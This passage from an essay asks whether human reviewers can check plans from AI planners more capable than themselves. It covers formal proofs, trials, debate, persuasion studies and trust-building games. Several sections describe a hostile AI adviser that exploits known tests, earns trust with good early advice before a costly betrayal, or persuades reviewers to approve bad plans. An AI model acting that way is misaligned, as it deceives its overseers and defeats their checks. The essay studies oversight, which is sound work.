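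Companies that process millions of requests a day will find that hard to ignore. Unwritten reasoning also protects a developer's investment, since rivals can't train their own models on it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, told Pachocki that even if OpenAI goes no further, others might.

Experience with voluntary restraint so far isn't encouraging. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that people on both sides of the Astra dispute had signed the 2025 joint paper, which asked developers to consider whether to proceed with architectures that lack readable reasoning, and to document the decision if they did. Fourteen months later, the public first heard about the loop from an anonymous source. The paper asked for disclosure and judgement rather than a ban, partly on the grounds that supervising the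 reasoning directly might turn out to make models safer, and a firm rule could prevent that.

Pachocki has since suggested firmer limits, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Developers would agree not to cross limits based on perplexity and other measurements until monitoring had reached a stated milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. A limit on perplexity would address the pressure that a limit on depth does not. But it would hold back the capability itself, so a company would give up much more than it would under a ban on loops.

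Competition should matter least for the plans that most need reading. A tenfold increase in computing cost is prohibitive for a chatbot with millions of users but negligible for a plan to rebuild a power grid, because the buyer will spend far more on engineers to review the plan. That buyer could insist on readable reasoning if any developer still sold it. But developers currently train one general model and sell it for both purposes, so the model that plans the grid will probably have the design that suits the chatbot.

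## Can people judge plans they could not have made?

Suppose the buyer of a power grid plan uses an AI planner that can't act, doesn't steer its users and writes out its reasoning in plain English. The buyer's engineers still have to decide whether the plan is good, and they may be like a weak chess player judging a grandmaster's move. How well they can judge it depends largely on how they can check it. They can check some plans by proof and others by a small trial. For many plans they can only weigh the arguments, and some they can test only by carrying them out.

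### Trusting a proof without reading it

A formal proof spells out every step in a language, such as Lean, that is precise enough for a computer to check. The checker accepts a step only if it follows by a fixed rule from the axioms or from steps already accepted. A wrong step fails whether its author was careless or dishonest. Someone who trusts the checker can accept a theorem without reading the proof or knowing how anyone found it. They need to read only the statement and the definitions it uses, and confirm that the proof adds no assumptions of its own. Lean can list the assumptions a proof uses.

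In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) proposed mathematics as a practical place to start work on safe oracles. They regarded computer algebra systems, which solve equations and work out integrals, as primitive mathematical oracles. These systems give answers without proofs, and the answers can be wrong. For example, a system that simplified √(x²) to x would be wrong for every negative x. Sarma and Hay warned that a larger AI system might exploit such flaws to give people answers that are hard to verify, so they wanted researchers to connect computer algebra to theorem provers, which check every step. The obstacle was that writing a formal proof was often harder than doing rigorous mathematics on paper, so people mostly reserved formal proofs for critical software and hardware.

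AI has since taken over much of that work. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the agents took about 88 hours to reach the result, and writing and checking the proof in Lean took another 17.

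On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. Many results have Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have formal proofs, and that by 7 October OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. A proof checker rejects sign errors automatically, but in an ordinary manuscript someone has to notice them. The independent panel of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release said its involvement didn't validate the results.

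Without formal proofs, people depend on experts, who are slow and can disagree. In February OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems set by leading mathematicians. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five attempts were probably correct, that one OpenAI had been confident about was wrong, and that several were still under review.

A formal proof doesn't show that its statement is the one people wanted. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes ten results that OpenAI published in August, in 249 pages, each with a Lean proof. A reader who trusts Lean can skip most of those pages and study the formal statements. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI as saying that the model that found the arguments also formalised them, so it presumably wrote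 the formal statements too. Mistakes in formal statements are common enough that contributors to Lean Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of conjectures written in Lean, are asked to fix them.

A proof can be worthless if the theorem is misstated. Suppose engineers ask for a proof, written in the proof assistant Lean, that a grid's spare capacity (supply minus demand) never falls below zero. If the file declares supply and demand as natural numbers, the theorem is trivially true even when demand exceeds supply, because Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers.

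Even a well-chosen statement is about a model of the grid. A proof can show that no line overloads if demand stays within the forecast, but not that the forecast is right.

### When the planner knows the test

An easy trial tests the plan or design itself, so it can also catch mistakes in the model. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) ask in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* what advice a person can safely accept from an adviser that might be hostile. If the adviser suggests inputs to a mathematical function and the person can easily compute the output, a hostile adviser can only waste a little of the person's time. If the person can test only some inputs, a friendly adviser would probably look for the best one among those.

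Imperfect tests cause more trouble. In another of their examples, someone tests a bridge design in a physics simulation, and a hostile adviser proposes changes that look like improvements but introduce a hidden flaw. Suppose one adviser in ten is hostile, friendly advisers' designs always pass the simulation, and a randomly chosen faulty design passes 1% of the time. If hostile advisers offered random faulty designs, a pass would reduce the chance that the adviser is hostile from 10% to about 0.1%. But a hostile adviser who knows the simulation can search for a faulty design that passes. If hostile advisers always find one, a pass leaves the chance at 10%.

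An honest planner's search can exploit mistakes in a simulation, just as it can exploit mistakes in a predictor. A laboratory test of Yudkowsky's protein is better evidence than a simulation of it, because a test tube has no programming errors for the planner to exploit. Engineers can also keep some tests secret from the planner.

### Chess with advisers who may be lying

Miller and colleagues mainly proposed studying untrusted oracles through chess. Before each move, a player would get advice from an AI much stronger than either the player or the opponent. The AI would be trying to make the player either win or lose, and the player would know only the odds of each. Those odds would be poor enough that the player would do better ignoring the advice than always following it.

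The adviser could suggest one move, several moves, or moves with reasons. To see whether the advice made any difference, the experimenters could have the player choose a move first and then allow a switch only to a suggested move. They would look for the lowest probability of a friendly adviser at which the player still benefits from the advice. A minimum of 40% would be worse news for people with a powerful oracle than a minimum of 20%.

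Honest advisers would also have trouble convincing people. The best move in chess can look very odd to a human, so a friendly adviser might have to recommend moves that both are strong and look strong to the player. It also can't earn trust by saying it is friendly, because a hostile adviser would say the same thing.

Miller and colleagues wanted to train AIs for these roles with the methods behind AlphaZero. A later and much smaller experiment, *Deception Chess*, used human advisers. In each of its two games, one adviser was honest and two tried to make the player lose.

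| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player | About 800–900 (US Chess Federation scale) | New to chess |
| Advisers | About 1500–1600 on the same scale | About 1900 on Chess.com |
| Computer opponent | Komodo 12, estimated at 1200–1300 | Komodo 10, officially 1400 on Chess.com |
| Result | Player won | Player lost |
| Did the player identify the honest adviser? | No, put 70% on one of the liars | Yes, after learning that there were two liars |

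The first player and his advisers were 700 points apart, a gap at which the stronger side should score about 98%. The first player still won, by judging the moves rather than the advisers. He said he recognised many of the suggested moves as good but would not have thought of them himself. That supports the idea that checking is easier than finding, though the liars made his task easier by giving mostly good advice in the first half to earn his trust. One of them also made up a warning that the queen might get trapped, which turned out to be correct and saved the player from a serious mistake that the honest adviser had supported. Later, out of distrust, the group rejected a winning simplification that the honest adviser proposed.

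In the second game, the player was running out of time when he captured a rook on a liar's advice, although the honest adviser insisted it was a terrible blunder. The advisers could not discuss more than a move or two ahead with a beginner, so they argued from general principles. The honest adviser had more trouble justifying his suggestions this way than the liars did.

We can't tell from two games with human advisers how people would do against an engine that lies. The beginner's trouble with chess notation and the clock may explain some of the difference, but a longer game might not help if the player can't follow the sequences of moves that would settle the argument.

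### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

If people can't follow the planner's reasons, it may be possible to teach people to. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), using chess ideas from AlphaZero that people might not have. They searched the network's internal activity for patterns that distinguished lines of play AlphaZero's search preferred from ones it rejected. They kept the patterns that another AI could learn from example positions and that differed from what human games contain.

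Four top grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated the ideas. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions and tried a new set of positions. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often after the training. This is the strongest evidence so far that teaching can help close the gap, because the grandmasters were already among the best players in the world and the ideas came from AlphaZero's network.

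But four grandmasters are too few to show how well the method would work for others, and their scores measured agreement with AlphaZero, not results in games. Chess players can also learn from AlphaZero without help from researchers. Miller and colleagues mention anecdotal signs that top players began pushing the pawns at the edge of the board more often after seeing its games. A grid engineer would have far fewer finished examples to study than a chess player does.

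*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes QUEEN, a model that draws on the internal representations of a chess network, picks a move and tries to explain the reasons for it in ordinary language. QUEEN is close to the self-explaining AlphaZero that Yudkowsky's critic proposed as a test, though someone would still have to check the explanations against the network.

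### One adviser or two

Most large plans depend on claims that nobody can prove or easily test, such as a forecast of electricity use in 20 years, so readers have to weigh arguments instead. If the planner is their only source, they are in what researchers call consultancy, where a single model argues for an answer and a less capable judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares deciding whether to accept a single model's answer to consultancy. In a debate, by contrast, two models argue for opposing answers and the judge decides between them.

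Consultancy, in which a judge hears from a single adviser, works well only when the adviser is right. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that weak AI judges did slightly better with a lone adviser than with a debate when the adviser had chosen the right answer, but much worse when it had chosen the wrong one. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human judges became more accurate as debaters became more skilled, but less accurate as lone advisers became more skilled. An interface with a single planner could therefore become less safe as the planner improves.

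Recent results with human judges are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a lone adviser stayed roughly the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). However, the judges who saw debates started lower, so they had more room to improve. They were also still wrong more than 40% of the time after the debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges reached 70.1% accuracy on factual claims about COVID-19 after a debate, and debate helped them more than a lone adviser who argued for the right answer half the time.

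However, a lone adviser that is wrong half the time is a weak baseline. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two human studies in which structured oversight methods did no better overall than consulting a capable model. That is a good reason to skip debate when the model is usually right. For plans that nobody can check, we don't know how often the model is right, so judges' performance when it is wrong matters more.

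In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps AI judges. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a critic either agreed or disagreed with the solution. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked what it said. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked much less once they had a critic. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

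A good critic in these tasks can point to something the judge can check, such as an input that makes the program fail. Finding that input may take great skill, but the judge needs almost none to run the program on it, and can do that instead of weighing arguments. The critic can't offer such a test for a claim like "the public will accept higher prices at peak times", because the judge can't check it by running a program.

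People also struggle to judge AI advice in more ordinary work. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared ways of combining human and AI judgement, using over 41,000 human decisions in medical diagnosis and other fields. It found that people couldn't tell correct advice from incorrect well enough. Collecting human and AI judgements independently and then combining them worked better than AI advice in all ten datasets. In a further comparison, this method outperformed AI advice that came with explanations, except where people's own accuracy was no better than a coin flip. People's accuracy could well be that low for plans they could not have made.

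### What approval is worth

Approval is evidence that a plan is good only to the extent that people approve good plans more often than bad ones. Suppose half of all plans are good, and reviewers approve 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. An approved plan then has an 83% chance of being good. If a persuasive planner gets reviewers to approve 90% of the bad ones, the chance falls to 51%. Approval would then be almost no evidence that a plan is good, even if every reviewer was sincere and read the whole plan.

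*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published in June 2026) shows how persuasive current models can be. People discussed a British policy question by text, typically for 14 minutes, without knowing whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The researchers measured how far people's views moved towards the persuader's on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had a neutral chat.

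| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI, average of two studies | 13.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win cash prizes. Coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. In a separate experiment, where people could donate to charity from a £1 bonus, AI raised donations by 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence.

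The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

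These people were giving opinions in a paid survey. Engineers reviewing a plan would have more time, more knowledge and a professional reason to look for mistakes, so they would probably be harder to mislead. The researchers had also told the AI to persuade, which a planner's developers would not have to do. When the researchers surveyed people again after five to ten months, a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. But even short-lived persuasion could be enough to get a plan approved, because it needs approval only once. And developers who train a planner on people's approval reward persuasion, even unintentionally.

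Given the result with shorter messages, an interface with a fixed display of a few checkable claims would remove much of the advantage the AI has in a chat window with unlimited answers. But even the restricted AI was as persuasive as a coached debater, so short messages alone don't make approval reliable.

### Plans that only their results can test

Some plans can't be checked by a proof, a useful trial or a decisive argument. For example, nobody can be sure how a new electricity market will work until people trade in it. The cautious approach is to begin with modest plans and rely on the planner more as those plans succeed, which is how Karnofsky's procedure builds trust.

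Miller and colleagues describe a game in which this approach works and a variation in which it fails. A player opens two doors in turn, and an adviser recommends a door each time. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. A friendly adviser can reveal the great prize on the first turn, but a hostile one never would, because it could then deny the player only the small prize, which is worth less. A player who finds the great prize first can therefore trust the next recommendation.

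Suppose one door hides a trap that goes off only if the player opens it second. If the great prize is worth 10 and the trap takes away 1,000, a hostile adviser will guide the player to the prize on the first turn to be trusted on the second. The hostile adviser could copy anything a friendly one could do to earn that trust, so the player can no longer use early success to tell them apart.

Small trials are therefore good for catching unintentional mistakes that appear at small scale, but they are weak evidence about a planner that might behave well until the stakes are high enough.

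A plan for a power grid would contain questions of all these kinds. Engineers could require a formal proof that the control software meets a specification, test a new switching sequence on one district, and pay a rival planner to find a storm that breaks the design. They could do this well without being able to produce the plan themselves, as long as they wrote the specification and chose the tests. They would be far less able to judge whether the forecast for 2050 is right, whether the public will accept the new prices, or whether the plan has some effect that nobody thought to ask about. For those questions, they would have to rely on arguments from a system that argues better than they do, or wait for results that arrive after the money is spent. People can therefore check a plan when someone can demonstrate its faults before it goes ahead, but they can't reliably check large, slow and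 irreversible plans whose faults appear only afterwards.
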